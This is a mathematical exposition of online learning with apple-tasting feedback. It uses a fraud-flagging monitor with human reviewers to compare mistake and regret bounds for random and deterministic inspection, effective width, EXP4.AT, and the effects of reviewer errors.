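The monitor also raises at most AL₁(H) false alarms. It flagged each of these cases because some surviving rule flags it. That rule had survived the earlier false alarms, so it classifies the earlier cases as harmless. The true rule classifies all the false alarms as harmless. Taken in order, the false alarms therefore form a line of cases with a rule at every exit and another at the end, which is an apple tree of width 1. Its depth is the number of false alarms, and no such tree is deeper than AL₁(H).

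This monitor lets a case through only when all the surviving rules classify it as harmless, so its hidden label would add no information. The monitor therefore has as much information as a learner that sees every label, but it gets that information by raising false alarms. With the four payment rules, it raises at most three false alarms, and it raises all three if no payment is fraudulent and the sizes arrive in increasing order.

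Chase and Mehalel show that if the sequence length T is at least AL₁(H)², no deterministic monitor can guarantee fewer than AL₁(H) mistakes. The adversary takes the longest line of cases and repeats each case up to AL₁(H) times. If the monitor flags a case, the adversary declares it harmless and moves to the next one. If the monitor lets all the copies through, the adversary declares them violations, and the monitor has made AL₁(H) mistakes on that case alone.

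### An adversary that repeats each case

The lower bound for randomized monitors uses blocks of repeated cases, as the accounts example did. In that example, the adversary walked down a tree of width 1, since it stopped after declaring one account fraudulent. In general, it can use a tree of width w = W(H) − 1, because trees of that width exist at every depth.

Ignoring rounding, the adversary uses a tree of depth √(wT) and repeats each case √(T/w) times to form a block. It labels each block by the same test as in the accounts example, then follows the branch for that label. In expectation, each harmless block adds at least half a false alarm, and each block of violations adds more than ½√(T/w) misses.

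A path that ends at its w-th violation produces at least w · ½√(T/w) = ½√(wT) expected mistakes. A path that runs to full depth has √(wT) blocks with at least half an expected mistake in each, so it also produces at least ½√(wT). The sequence has at most T cases, because √(wT) · √(T/w) = T. It is realizable because each path has a rule in H that fits it.

Once we allow for rounding, the constant in the theorem is 1/8 instead of 1/2:

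$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}]\;\ge\;\frac18\sqrt{(W(H)-1)\,T}\qquad\text{for } T\ge W(H)-1.$$

When W(H) is at least 2 and the sequence is long, the upper bound is at most 3√((W(H) − 1)T). The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 24, so the effective width gives the growth rate but not a precise forecast.

If up to k accounts may be fraudulent, the effective width is k + 1, and the upper bound over T payments is k + 2√(kT). For nine accounts and 10,000 payments, the bound is 609, slightly worse than the 591 from the base learner that treats every account as harmless until proven otherwise. The adversary for this example uses a tree of width 9 and depth 300, presents each account about 33 times, and forces roughly 150 mistakes.

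### Why there are only three rates

If AL₁(H) is finite, the monitor that flags every doubtful case makes at most AL₁(H) mistakes, however large T is. If AL₁(H) is infinite, the class has no longest line, so for any T the adversary can find a line of √T cases and use it to force about ½√T mistakes. No class has a rate between these, such as log T, because AL₁(H) is always either finite or infinite.

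The gap between √T and T has a similar explanation. If L(H) is finite, random inspection with w = L(H) + 1 gives a bound of order √T. If L(H) is infinite, mistake trees exist at every depth, so the adversary can walk down a tree of depth T and choose each branch by tossing a fair coin. Even a monitor that sees every label is then wrong half the time on average, so every monitor makes at least T/2 mistakes on some sequence. A monitor that ignores the cases and guesses by coin toss also makes T/2 mistakes on average, so no monitor can guarantee better than random guessing.

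Even a simple class can reach the order-T rate. Suppose each payment has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the fraudulent payments are exactly those above an unknown threshold. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, give thresholds on this continuous scale as an example of a class with infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary presents a score in the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie, and tosses a coin for the label. Either label leaves half of the range, which the adversary can divide again in the next round.

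The same three rates, up to logarithmic factors, appear in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), which studies learners that predict a set of possible labels. A prediction is wrong if the observed label falls outside the set, or if the set includes a label that the true rule excludes. An observed label can reveal that a set was too narrow, but a set that is too wide can fit everything the learner observes, so this mistake can stay hidden, like a missed violation. Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting class into a class for this problem with the same best mistake bound, which explains why the rates match.

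### A risk score with 1,023 levels

Real risk scores usually have a limited number of levels. Suppose they run from 1 to 1,023, and the true rule flags every payment at or above some threshold. H then contains 1,024 rules, including the one that flags nothing. With full information, the best strategy is binary search, and L(H) = log₂ 1,024 = 10. This matches the exact formula in Daga and Ramu's paper, which says that c threshold rules have Littlestone dimension log₂ c, rounded down.

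The longest line of cases contains all 1,023 scores in increasing order. Each score could be the first one above the threshold, and all of them could be harmless. So AL₁(H) = 1,023 and W(H) = 1. The class belongs to the group with a constant bound, but the constant is about a hundred times the Littlestone dimension.

A monitor that flags every doubtful case does badly if there is no fraud and the scores arrive in increasing order. A false alarm at score 1 rules out only the threshold at 1, a false alarm at score 2 only the threshold at 2, and so on up to 1,023. (If the monitor could choose the order, it would start at the top, and its first false alarm would settle every lower score.)

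Random inspection with the Standard Optimal Algorithm has w = 11 and a mistake bound of 10 + 2√(10T). The bound is about 642 for T = 10,000, which is lower than the 1,023 from flagging every doubtful case, but it rises to about 6,335 for T = 1,000,000.

The choice w = 11 is not the best one here, so we should check whether a different base learner would help before concluding that random inspection loses on long sequences. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) study a related problem, in which a learner may pass a difficult case to a human instead of predicting. They calculate how many mistakes and abstentions such a learner needs in total if it may make at most k mistakes. For threshold rules, their formula with k = w − 1 also gives AL_w(H), which we need for this check.

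The formula works by counting the ends of a tree. An apple tree of width w and depth d has

$$\binom d0+\binom d1+\dots+\binom dw$$

ends, and each end needs a different rule. Threshold rules have a natural order, so they can fill any tree that has no more ends than there are rules. AL_w(H) is therefore the largest d for which the sum is at most 1,024. For w = 2, depth 44 needs 1 + 44 + 946 = 991 rules and depth 45 needs 1,036, so AL₂(H) = 44.

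| Width w | Misses allowed to the base learner | AL_w | Guarantee, T = 10,000 | Guarantee, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 1 | 44 | 244 | 2,044 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 301 | 2,846 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 358 | 3,476 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 | 642 | 6,335 |

Allowing the base learner one miss reduces its maximum number of false alarms from 1,023 to 44. Allowing more misses prevents few additional false alarms and requires more random inspection.

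The base learner for w = 2 starts by predicting "harmless" for scores from 1 to 33 and flagging everything from 34 upwards. If a payment with score 34 turns out to be harmless, it rules out every threshold up to 34 and predicts "harmless" up to score 77. If a payment with score 20 turns out to be fraudulent, only the thresholds from 1 to 20 remain, and from then on it flags every doubtful score. When T = 10,000, the monitor in the apple-tasting version also inspects 1% of the payments that the base learner predicts are harmless. When T = 1,000,000, it inspects 0.1% of them.

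With this better base learner, random inspection has the lower guarantee up to about 240,000 cases, compared with about 26,000 with the Standard Optimal Algorithm. The comparison still comes out the same way at both horizons.

This class has a constant bound in the limit, but on sequences of ordinary length it behaves like a class with a √T bound. For T = 10,000, the adversary can present 100 different scores in increasing order, each 100 times, and force at least 50 expected mistakes, the same as with an unlimited supply of accounts. For T = 1,000,000, it can present all 1,023 scores 977 times each and force at least 488. It then has no new scores left, and the expected number of mistakes can't exceed 1,023 however long the sequence is. The classification describes what happens when T is large compared with AL₁(H)², so in practice we need to know how T compares with AL₁(H)² as well as whether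 AL₁(H) is finite.

A more flexible family of rules need not be much harder to learn. Suppose fraud falls between unknown lower and upper score limits. Daga and Ramu's exact formula for intervals gives a Littlestone dimension of 18 for 1,023 levels. AL₁ is still 1,023, since a line of cases can't include the same score twice. For T = 10,000, random inspection with the Standard Optimal Algorithm then guarantees at most about 867 mistakes, while flagging every doubtful case still guarantees at most 1,023.

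### Rare violations of many kinds

To test whether a class requires random inspection, we can look for an endless list of cases in which each one could be a violation even if all the earlier ones are harmless. If such a list exists, AL₁(H) is infinite and the monitor can't avoid making on the order of √T mistakes. This happens when violations are rare, can take an unlimited number of forms, and share no feature that the rules could use, so the monitor can't rule out a violation in the next unfamiliar case however many harmless ones it has inspected.

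If the number of kinds of violation is capped at k, the number of mistakes stays at order √(kT). Without a cap, the Littlestone dimension is infinite and the bound is T/2.

However, about half the cases in the sequence behind that bound are violations, so it doesn't model rare violations. Suppose that 10,000 payments include 50 frauds, each of a different kind, so that catching one doesn't help the monitor catch another. A monitor that flags nothing makes 50 mistakes. One that flags 1% of payments at random raises about 100 false alarms and still misses 49 or 50 frauds, making about 149 mistakes.

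Even if a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, that doesn't justify random inspection in this example. With one fraud in 200 payments, flagging a random payment is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs more than 199 times as much as a false alarm. Above that ratio, flagging every payment would be better than flagging 1% of them. In the theory, random inspection helps because violations repeat, so one detection identifies a kind of violation that the monitor would otherwise keep missing.

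How often cases repeat depends partly on how the designer describes them. If every payment counts as a new kind, nothing repeats. Describing payments by 20 yes/no attributes makes the number of kinds finite, but still too large to help in practice. For Littlestone's class with one rule per combination of attributes, AL₁ is 1,048,575, and flagging every doubtful case has a better guarantee than random inspection only after about 275 billion payments. A coarser description, such as a score with 1,023 levels, reduces this to a practical number of payments. But it can also put fraudulent and honest payments in the same group. The bounds in this section then don't apply, because they all require that some rule in the class labels every case correctly.

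## Learning when no rule is perfect or reviewers make errors

Suppose that, on the risk score with 1,023 levels, every payment scoring 500 or more is fraudulent. A monitor that flags every doubtful case flags a payment scoring 900, and the reviewer mistakenly labels it harmless. The monitor then discards every threshold up to 900, including the true one at 500, and from then on it lets through all payments scoring from 500 to 900. It gets no labels for those payments, so it cannot correct the error, and one wrong label can lead to almost T missed frauds.

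A monitor with full information would at least discover the error, because the next fraud scoring 900 or less would contradict every remaining rule. The apple-tasting monitor flags only scores above 900, and those payments are fraudulent, so it never sees a contradiction. A monitor with random inspection would eventually find one of the missed frauds, but then no remaining rule would fit the labels, and the mistake bound would no longer hold.

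One repair is to keep each rule until more than k labels contradict it, where k is the number of mistakes the best rule makes. Chase and Mehalel show that for classes with effective width 1, some monitor using this repair makes a number of mistakes proportional to k. The constant of proportionality depends on the class, though, so each wrong label may cause many mistakes. To get a guarantee in which k is multiplied only by 1, the monitor needs to reduce a rule's weight gradually.

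### Expert advice and exponential weights

In prediction with expert advice, the learner receives N predictions for each case before making its own. The sources of these predictions are called experts, and an expert can be a person, a rule, another program or a fixed decision such as "flag everything". The theory doesn't assume that any of them is good. The learner only tries not to make many more mistakes than the expert that turns out to have made the fewest.

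The standard method is exponential weights. With full information it works like this:

1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. The monitor flags a case with probability equal to the share of the total weight on experts that predict 1.
3. When the label arrives, the monitor multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

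With η = 0.01, an expert that has made 100 more mistakes than another has about 37% of the other's weight. No weight reaches zero, so an expert that starts badly can recover.

The random choice in step 2 is necessary. An adversary who can compute the monitor's prediction can always choose the opposite label, so the monitor is wrong in all T rounds. Of the two experts "flag everything" and "flag nothing", one is wrong in at most T/2 rounds, so the regret is at least T/2.

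To bound the monitor's mistakes, we can follow the total weight. If a share m of the weight is on experts that turn out to be wrong, the monitor errs with probability m, and the total weight falls by a factor of 1 − (1 − e^(−η))m. After all T cases, the total is therefore at most N·e^(−(1 − e^(−η))M), where M is the monitor's expected number of mistakes. It is also at least e^(−ηm\*), the weight of the best expert, which made m\* mistakes. Taking logarithms gives

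$$M\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,m^*+\ln N}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

For small η, this is roughly m\* + ln N/η + ηm\*/2. A small learning rate makes the monitor slow to find the best expert, and a large one makes it overreact to single mistakes. The best learning rate gives a regret of order √(T ln N), which is the best possible order, as Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*. The regret depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so doubling that number raises the regret only slightly.

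### The EXP4.AT algorithm

Under apple-tasting feedback, step 3 is impossible for cases that the monitor lets through. Raman and colleagues solve this with an algorithm they call EXP4.AT. It keeps a share qᵢ of the total weight for each expert i, starting at 1/N, and does the following for each case:

1. It collects the experts' predictions, each 0 or 1.
2. It adds up the shares of the experts that predict 1. Call this weighted vote v.
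3. It computes the flagging probability f = (1 − η)v + η.
4. It flags the case with probability f.
5. If it flagged the case, it sees the label and gives each expert that was wrong an estimated loss of 1/f. Experts that were right get 0. If it let the case through, every expert gets 0.
6. It multiplies each share by e^(−η × estimated loss), then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.

Step 3 keeps the flagging probability at or above η. If every expert predicts "harmless", v is 0 and the monitor still flags with probability η, which serves as the inspection rate. If every expert predicts "violation", the monitor always flags.

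Dividing by f in step 5 is a form of importance weighting, which corrects for the monitor seeing some labels more often than others. Suppose expert A raises 100 false alarms on cases that the monitor flags half the time, while expert B misses 100 violations on cases that it flags 1% of the time. On average, the monitor sees 50 of A's mistakes and one of B's, so B would look far better than it is if the monitor simply counted the mistakes it saw. Dividing by f makes each of A's visible mistakes count as 2 and each of B's as 100, so both have an expected total of 100.

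In general, let ℓ(y) be 1 if predicting y would be a mistake and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ̂(y) be the estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\ell(y)]=f\cdot\frac{\ell(y)}{f}+(1-f)\cdot 0=\ell(y),$$

$$0\le\hat\ell(y)\le\frac1f\le\frac1\eta .$$

The first line shows that the estimate is unbiased, so it equals the true loss on average. The second shows that the floor η limits how large the estimate can get. Since the exponent in step 6 is at most η × 1/η = 1, a single label leaves an expert with at least 37% of its previous weight before rescaling. A reviewer's error can therefore lower the best rule's weight but can't reduce it to zero.

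### The regret bound

With η = √(ln N/(2T)), EXP4.AT has an expected regret of at most 3√(T ln N) for any sequence of labels. For T = 1,000,000 cases and N = 1,000 experts, the floor is about 0.19% and the expected regret is at most about 7,900. If the best expert gets 30,000 cases wrong, the monitor is expected to get at most about 37,900 wrong. If T is unknown, the doubling trick multiplies the regret bound by at most 3.42.

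The proof follows the total weight again, with estimated losses in place of true ones. It gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\eta T_0+\eta T,$$

where T₀ is the number of harmless cases. The first term is the cost of starting with only 1/N of the weight on the best expert. The second covers the needless inspections that the floor causes, and the third covers the noise in the estimates.

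The noise term is as small as ηT because the largest loss estimates have little effect on the experts' shares of the weight. When the flagging probability is at its floor, an inspected violation adds about 538 to the estimated loss of every expert that missed it. The probability is that low only if the experts that missed the violation have nearly all the weight. Their weights all fall by the same factor, so most of the change disappears when the algorithm rescales the shares. Suppose experts with 0.1% of the weight predict "violation". The monitor flags the case with a probability of about 0.29%, and if it finds a violation, the share of the experts that predicted it rises to about 0.19%. Their share nearly doubles, but it is still so small that the monitor's behaviour changes little.

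With full information, a sharper version of the weight argument gives a bound of √(½T ln N), or about 1,860 in this example. The proof for EXP4.AT gives 2√(2T ln N), or about 7,430, which Raman and colleagues round up to 3√(T ln N). Hiding the labels of unflagged cases therefore makes the bound four times as large, but it still grows as √T.

The bound is weak when violations are rare. If only 5,000 of the million cases are violations, a monitor that flags nothing makes 5,000 mistakes, while the guarantee for EXP4.AT allows up to 7,900 more mistakes than the best expert makes. If every expert always predicts "harmless", the floor alone causes about 1,850 false alarms.

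### From experts to infinite classes

If H is finite, each rule can serve as an expert. The 1,024 threshold rules for the risk score give nearly the same numbers as the 1,000 experts above. An infinite class needs another step, because ln N would be infinite.

Raman and colleagues use the fact that the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most L(H) mistakes on any sequence that some rule labels correctly. They create one expert for each set of at most L(H) rounds. Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm and follows its predictions, except in the chosen rounds, where it predicts the opposite. The expert gives its own predictions to the algorithm as if they were the true labels, so it needs no feedback.

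For every rule h in H, one of these experts makes the same predictions as h. If the Standard Optimal Algorithm were run on the sequence with the labels that h assigns, it would err in at most L(H) rounds. The expert that reverses the algorithm's predictions in exactly those rounds reproduces h. The experts therefore include one that makes the same predictions as the best rule in H.

For the class with one fraudulent account, L(H) = 1. One expert flags nothing. Each of the others corresponds to one round and flags that round's account as fraudulent from then on. With 10,000 payments, this gives 10,001 experts, even if the number of accounts is unlimited.

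In general there are at most about T^L(H) experts, so ln N is at most about L(H)·ln T. Together with a lower bound from the full-information setting, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{L(H)\,T}{8}}\;\le\;\text{best possible regret}\;\le\;3\sqrt{L(H)\,T\ln T}.$$

This settled whether apple tasting is still feasible when the labels are noisy, a question Long and colleagues had left open in 2000. It is feasible for exactly the classes that are learnable with full information, which are those with a finite Littlestone dimension.

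The adversary behind the lower bound walks down a mistake tree, showing the case at each node k = T/L(H) times in a row and tossing a coin for each label. Any monitor gets half of the labels wrong on average. In each block of k copies, one label usually comes up more often by chance, and the adversary follows the branch for that label, so some rule in H predicts the more frequent label in every block. On average, this rule makes at least √(k/8) fewer mistakes per block than the monitor, or at least √(L(H)·T/8) fewer over all L(H) blocks.

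This argument applies to classes with effective width 1 as well. A monitor that needs at most one mistake to find the only honest account can't avoid a regret of order √T once the labels are noisy. For classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, the guarantees compare as follows:

| | Full information | Apple tasting |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule is perfect | at most L(H) mistakes | constant or order √T, depending on W(H) |
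| No rule is perfect | regret of order √(L(H)·T) | the same order, up to a factor of √(ln T) |

Apple-tasting feedback makes the most difference when the labels are clean, because with noisy labels even a monitor that sees every label has regret of order √T.

The upper bound for infinite classes shows what is possible in principle, but the algorithm is often impossible to run. With L(H) = 10 and a million cases, it would need about 3 × 10^53 experts. For a finite class, using the rules themselves as experts also gives a smaller bound. For the risk score at T = 1,000,000, the general formula gives about 35,300, compared with 7,900 when its 1,024 rules are the experts.

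### Is the logarithm necessary?

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 32 for a million cases, partly because of the factor √(ln T). With full information, the best regret is of order √(L(H)·T), without that factor, a known result that *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses. Raman and colleagues asked whether the same holds for apple tasting. The question still appears to be open, since Devale and colleagues quote the bound with the logarithm in November 2026.

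Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the learner has no class of rules and is compared only with "flag everything" and "flag nothing". Their algorithm normally lets cases through, but in each round it has a small probability κ of starting a trial, during which it flags every case. The trial continues only while flagging has made fewer mistakes since the trial began than letting cases through would have made. A completed trial therefore makes at most one more mistake than letting everything through.

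The expected number of trials is at most κT, so the algorithm's regret against "flag nothing" is of order κT. Its regret against "flag everything" has an additional term of order 1/κ, the average wait before a trial begins. With κ = 1/√T, both terms are of order √T, without a logarithm. The result holds even if each switch between the two actions is penalized as much as a mistake. So the feedback by itself doesn't cause the logarithm in the general bound, which comes from the large number of experts.

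### Random and consistent reviewer errors

*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to interpret imperfect labels. Either the labels are true and no rule fits them all, or a perfect rule exists and some labels are false. The regret formula is the same under both interpretations, but the difference matters for a monitor whose labels come from human reviewers, because the formula counts a mistake whenever the monitor disagrees with the label a reviewer gives, or would have given if the monitor had flagged the case.

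Random errors do limited harm. The following calculation comes from the regret bound and is not a theorem in one of the papers. Suppose that some rule in H is truly perfect and that reviewers get each label wrong independently with probability ρ. The perfect rule then disagrees with about ρT labels. Let M be the monitor's expected number of true mistakes and R the regret bound. A correct prediction disagrees with the reviewer's label with probability ρ, and a mistaken one with probability 1 − ρ, so

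$$\rho T+(1-2\rho)M\;\le\;\rho T+R,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M\le\frac{R}{1-2\rho}.$$

With R = 7,900, a reviewer error rate of 1% raises the upper bound on the monitor's true mistakes to about 8,100, a rate of 10% raises it to about 9,900, and a rate of 40% raises it to about 39,000. The monitor can learn to be much more accurate than its reviewers because their errors are random and don't consistently support any particular wrong rule.

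Consistent errors have the opposite effect. Suppose 20,000 of the million cases are fraudulent refunds, and reviewers judge them all harmless. H contains one rule that flags every fraud and another that flags every fraud except refunds. By the reviewers' labels, the first rule makes 20,000 mistakes and the second makes none. With 1,000 experts, the estimated losses reduce the first rule's weight relative to the second's by a factor of about e^37.

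The guarantee then works against the monitor's purpose. Under the reviewers' labels, every refund the monitor flags counts as a false alarm, and the guarantee limits it to 7,900 mistakes in expectation. So it lets through at least 12,100 of the 20,000 fraudulent refunds in expectation. A better algorithm, with smaller regret, would miss even more.

More inspections wouldn't help either, because the extra labels would come from the same reviewers. To discover the error, someone would need labels from a source that doesn't share it, such as a customer complaint or a second team with different instructions.

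The theory also assumes that the reviewer's label doesn't depend on the monitor's decision. If reviewers look less carefully at cases they know the monitor selected at random, they are more likely to overlook violations. These errors are especially harmful at the floor, where the monitor counts each label about 538 times.

### A Bayesian monitor for random labels

EXP4.AT allows for the worst possible sequence of labels. Grant and Leslie instead assume that each label is random and that its probability follows a logistic model. The model multiplies each of a case's d numerical features by its own unknown coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into the probability that the case is a violation.

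If the monitor knew this probability, it could compare expected losses. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed violation has a loss of 10, and the intervention after a correct flag has a loss of 1. Flagging then always has a loss of 1, while letting a case through has an expected loss of 10 times the probability of a violation. The monitor should flag whenever the probability exceeds 10%.

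The coefficients are unknown, so the monitor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over their possible values, and updates it with the label from each flagged case. It decides each case by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one set of coefficients at random from the current distribution and acting as if they were correct. While this distribution is wide, the draws vary a lot, and some lead the monitor to flag cases that its average estimate would let through. As labels narrow the distribution, the draws become more alike and this exploration declines, with no fixed inspection rate.

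Grant and Leslie prove a regret bound of order √(dT log T) relative to a monitor that knows the true coefficients, where d is the number of features. The bound holds on average over the prior, which is a weaker guarantee than a worst-case bound. The earlier algorithm CBP-SIDE has a worst-case bound of order d²·log T·√T, which grows faster with d by a factor of d^(3/2), or about 89 for 20 features.

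Exact Thompson sampling isn't practical here because the updated distribution has no convenient form, so Grant and Leslie use an approximation. It outperformed existing methods on simulated data, but they point to evidence that in some related problems even a small constant approximation error can make the regret grow in proportion to T. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* presents two algorithms that avoid sampling. One uses confidence bounds, and the other estimates the probabilities with a standard online regression method.

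### When several labels are acceptable

Reviewers may also disagree because more than one label is acceptable. In Kosoy's set-prediction problem, each rule gives a case a set of allowed labels. To convert an apple-tasting rule to this form, Kosoy always allows the label 1 and allows the label 0 only where the original rule assigns 0. A violation then has the allowed set {1}, and a harmless case has {0, 1}. Predicting {1} corresponds to flagging the case, and predicting a set that contains 0 to letting it through.

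| Apple tasting | Predicted set | Allowed set | Label the adversary can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | {1} | {0, 1} | 0, which exposes the mistake |
| Missed violation | {0, 1} | {1} | 1 |
| Harmless case let through | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | 1 |

The learner sees the same label in the last two rows, so it can't tell a missed violation from a correct decision. The two problems have exactly the same best mistake bound for deterministic learners at every horizon, but this result covers only the realizable setting.

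Other models with several acceptable labels can become impossible to learn without such an assumption. In *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that predicts one label and then sees one acceptable label, though there may be others. They show that regret can grow in proportion to T even with only two rules.

A small example shows why. Suppose the only rules are "always 0" and "always 1". The adversary secretly picks one and counts its label as acceptable in every round, so that rule never errs. In each round the adversary also tosses a coin, shows the result to the learner, and counts that label as acceptable too. The learner sees only the coin tosses, which contain no information about the secret rule, so its prediction differs from both acceptable labels a quarter of the time. Its regret is T/4 for any number of rounds T.

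## Random versus predictable inspection

Suppose a monitor inspects every hundredth payment instead of a random 1%. An adversary who knows the schedule can make every hundredth payment honest and send all the others from the fraudulent account a. Over 10,000 payments, the monitor misses 9,900 frauds, whereas random inspection misses at most 99 on average.

A fixed schedule is an especially bad deterministic monitor, though, because it ignores which accounts it has already let through. When some rule is perfect and learners have full information, deterministic learners match the best mistake bounds up to a constant factor. Raman and colleagues asked whether deterministic monitors can also learn under apple-tasting feedback. They gave algorithms for classes with effective width 1 and classes with Littlestone dimension 1, and conjectured that deterministic monitors can learn in general. Chase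 and Mehalel proved the conjecture, showing that every class learnable with full information has a deterministic monitor that learns it under apple-tasting feedback. The number of extra mistakes depends on the class and, above all, on how many wrong labels the monitor has to tolerate.

### Counting what each rule would have flagged

The algorithm for classes with L(H) = 1 keeps a count for each rule. The count is the number of cases that the rule would have flagged and the monitor let through. When a case arrives, the monitor does the following:

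1. If all surviving rules agree on the case, it predicts what they predict.
2. If only one surviving rule calls the case harmless, it flags the case.
3. Otherwise, only one surviving rule calls the case a violation. If that rule's count has reached r, the monitor flags the case. If not, it lets the case through and adds 1 to the count.

After each flag, the monitor eliminates the rules that contradict the label.

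Step 3 relies on the class having Littlestone dimension L(H) = 1. If two or more rules labeled the case harmless and two or more labeled it a violation, each group would contain two rules that differ on some other case. That would give a complete mistake tree of depth 2, which would make L(H) at least 2.

Assume that some rule is perfect. The monitor can then make mistakes in three ways.

- A false alarm in step 2 leaves only one rule, which must be the true one. This happens at most once.
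- A false alarm in step 3 eliminates a rule whose count has reached r. Each case that the monitor lets through raises only one count, so at most T/r rules ever get that far.
- A missed violation can only happen in step 3, and the one rule that calls the case a violation is then the true rule. Each miss raises its count by 1. Once the count reaches r, the monitor flags every such case, so there are at most r misses.

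The total is at most

$$1+\frac Tr+r,$$

which is smallest at r = √T, where it equals 1 + 2√T.

With T = 10,000, a very simple algorithm for the accounts lets through the first 100 payments from each account, inspects the next one, and uses the result to decide how to treat the account from then on. It makes at most 201 mistakes on any sequence, compared with an expected 199 for random inspection. An adversary who has read the code can cause 198 mistakes by sending 101 payments from each of 98 honest accounts, which produces 98 false alarms, and then switching to account a, which gets 100 payments through before the monitor catches it.

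The same idea works if up to nine accounts are fraudulent, although L(H) is then 9. If the monitor inspects the 34th payment from each account, it raises at most 294 false alarms and misses at most 9 × 33 = 297 frauds. The maximum total of 591 mistakes equals the ceiling for random inspection with nine fraudulent accounts. Predictable inspection does not raise the ceiling here because inspecting a payment tests only one account.

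### When many rules would flag the same case

Counting fails when the rules overlap. For the risk score with 1,023 levels, suppose a monitor with r = 100 flags a payment whenever a surviving threshold rule with a count of 100 would flag it. The adversary sends 100 harmless payments with the top score. Every threshold rule would have flagged them, so all 1,023 counts rise to 100. The adversary then sends one harmless payment at each score, from 1 upwards. Each false alarm eliminates only one threshold, so the monitor flags all of these payments and makes 1,023 mistakes in 1,123 payments.

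To avoid this, the monitor should consider the rules together and flag a case early if a label would test many of them at once. Chase and Mehalel do this with a variation of exponential weights. In the versions for full information and in EXP4.AT, a rule's weight falls when it makes a mistake. Here it rises whenever the monitor lets through a case that the rule would have flagged. For N rules, one of them perfect, a version with simple constants works like this:

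1. Every rule starts with a weight of 1.
2. When a case arrives, the monitor adds up the weights of the surviving rules that call it a violation. It flags the case if the sum is at least N.
3. If it lets the case through, it multiplies the weights of those rules by 1 + ε.
4. If it flags the case and the label is "harmless", it eliminates those rules.

The proof uses the total weight of the rules, which starts at N. Each case let through adds less than εN, because the rules whose weights grow had a combined weight below N. Each false alarm removes at least N. The total can't become negative, so there are at most 1 + εT false alarms.

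For the misses, we need only the true rule's weight. Each miss multiplies it by 1 + ε, and just before a miss it must be below N, or the monitor would have flagged the case. There are therefore at most 1 + ln N/ln(1 + ε) misses. With ε = √(ln N/T), the two ceilings are nearly equal, and

$$\text{mistakes}\;\le\;2+2\sqrt{T\ln N}+\tfrac12\ln N .$$

In the example with the risk score, N is 1,024 and ε is about 0.026 for T = 10,000. The monitor lets through the first payment with the top score because the 1,023 rules that would flag it have a combined weight of 1,023. Their weight then rises to about 1,050, so the monitor flags the second such payment, and that one false alarm eliminates all of them. The monitor makes at most about 530 mistakes on any sequence, compared with guarantees of 642 for random inspection with the Standard Optimal Algorithm and 244 for random inspection with the best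 base learner.

For infinite classes, the monitor can use the same experts as in the agnostic setting, for which ln N is about L(H)·ln T. This gives Chase and Mehalel's general bound, of order √(L(H)·T·log T). Random inspection achieves order √(L(H)·T). For L(H) = 10 and a million cases, the formula above allows about 22,000 mistakes, while random inspection allows about 6,300 in expectation. Random inspection also needs only one copy of the base learner, whereas the deterministic monitor would need a weight for each of about 3 × 10^53 experts.

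### Where the logarithm comes from

Chase and Mehalel show that deterministic monitors can't avoid the logarithm on some classes. They can avoid it on the accounts, where counting gives a bound of 1 + 2√T.

Suppose there are 10^12 possible rules, and each case violates a different 0.5% of them, as if chosen at random. The label "harmless" eliminates 0.5% of the rules, while the label "violation" eliminates 99.5%. Five or six confirmed violations are enough to identify the true rule. But an adversary that can compute the monitor's next decision will declare every flagged case harmless, so the monitor never receives a confirmed violation. It would need about 5,500 false alarms to get down to one rule. If it flags far fewer cases than that, many rules survive, and about 5,000 of the million cases it let through violate a typical surviving rule. The adversary can then choose such a rule as the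 true one.

When the monitor inspects at random, the adversary has to choose a case's label before the monitor draws whether to inspect it. If the adversary labels the case a violation, the monitor may inspect it and receive the informative label.

The exponential-weights algorithm above does nothing when an inspection confirms a violation, and its guarantee still holds. Kosoy's translation into set prediction gives stronger evidence that these confirmations don't help deterministic monitors in the worst case. In the translated problem, the label 1 no longer confirms a violation, yet the best mistake bound for deterministic monitors is unchanged. Choosing at random can at most halve the number of mistakes in that problem, because inspections can't confirm violations.

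The gap between deterministic and random monitors is therefore a factor of √(log T), up to constants. This factor grows very slowly, and for a million cases √(ln T) is about 3.7. Devale and colleagues note that the gap could also appear when the learner chooses the order of the cases.

### When the best rule makes k mistakes

The gap can be far wider if the labels contain errors. Let k be the number of labels that the best rule gets wrong. Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the class, Chase and Mehalel obtain these rates for k ≥ 1:

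| Effective width | Random monitor | Deterministic monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | k |
| 2 or more, but finite | k + √T | √(kT) |
| infinite | T | T |

Only the middle row has a gap between random and deterministic monitors. With T = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000, both k and √T are 1,000, so a random monitor makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes, while a deterministic one makes on the order of 32,000. The ratio of the two expressions is largest at this value of k, where it is about 16. It is about 3 when k = 10 or k = 100,000.

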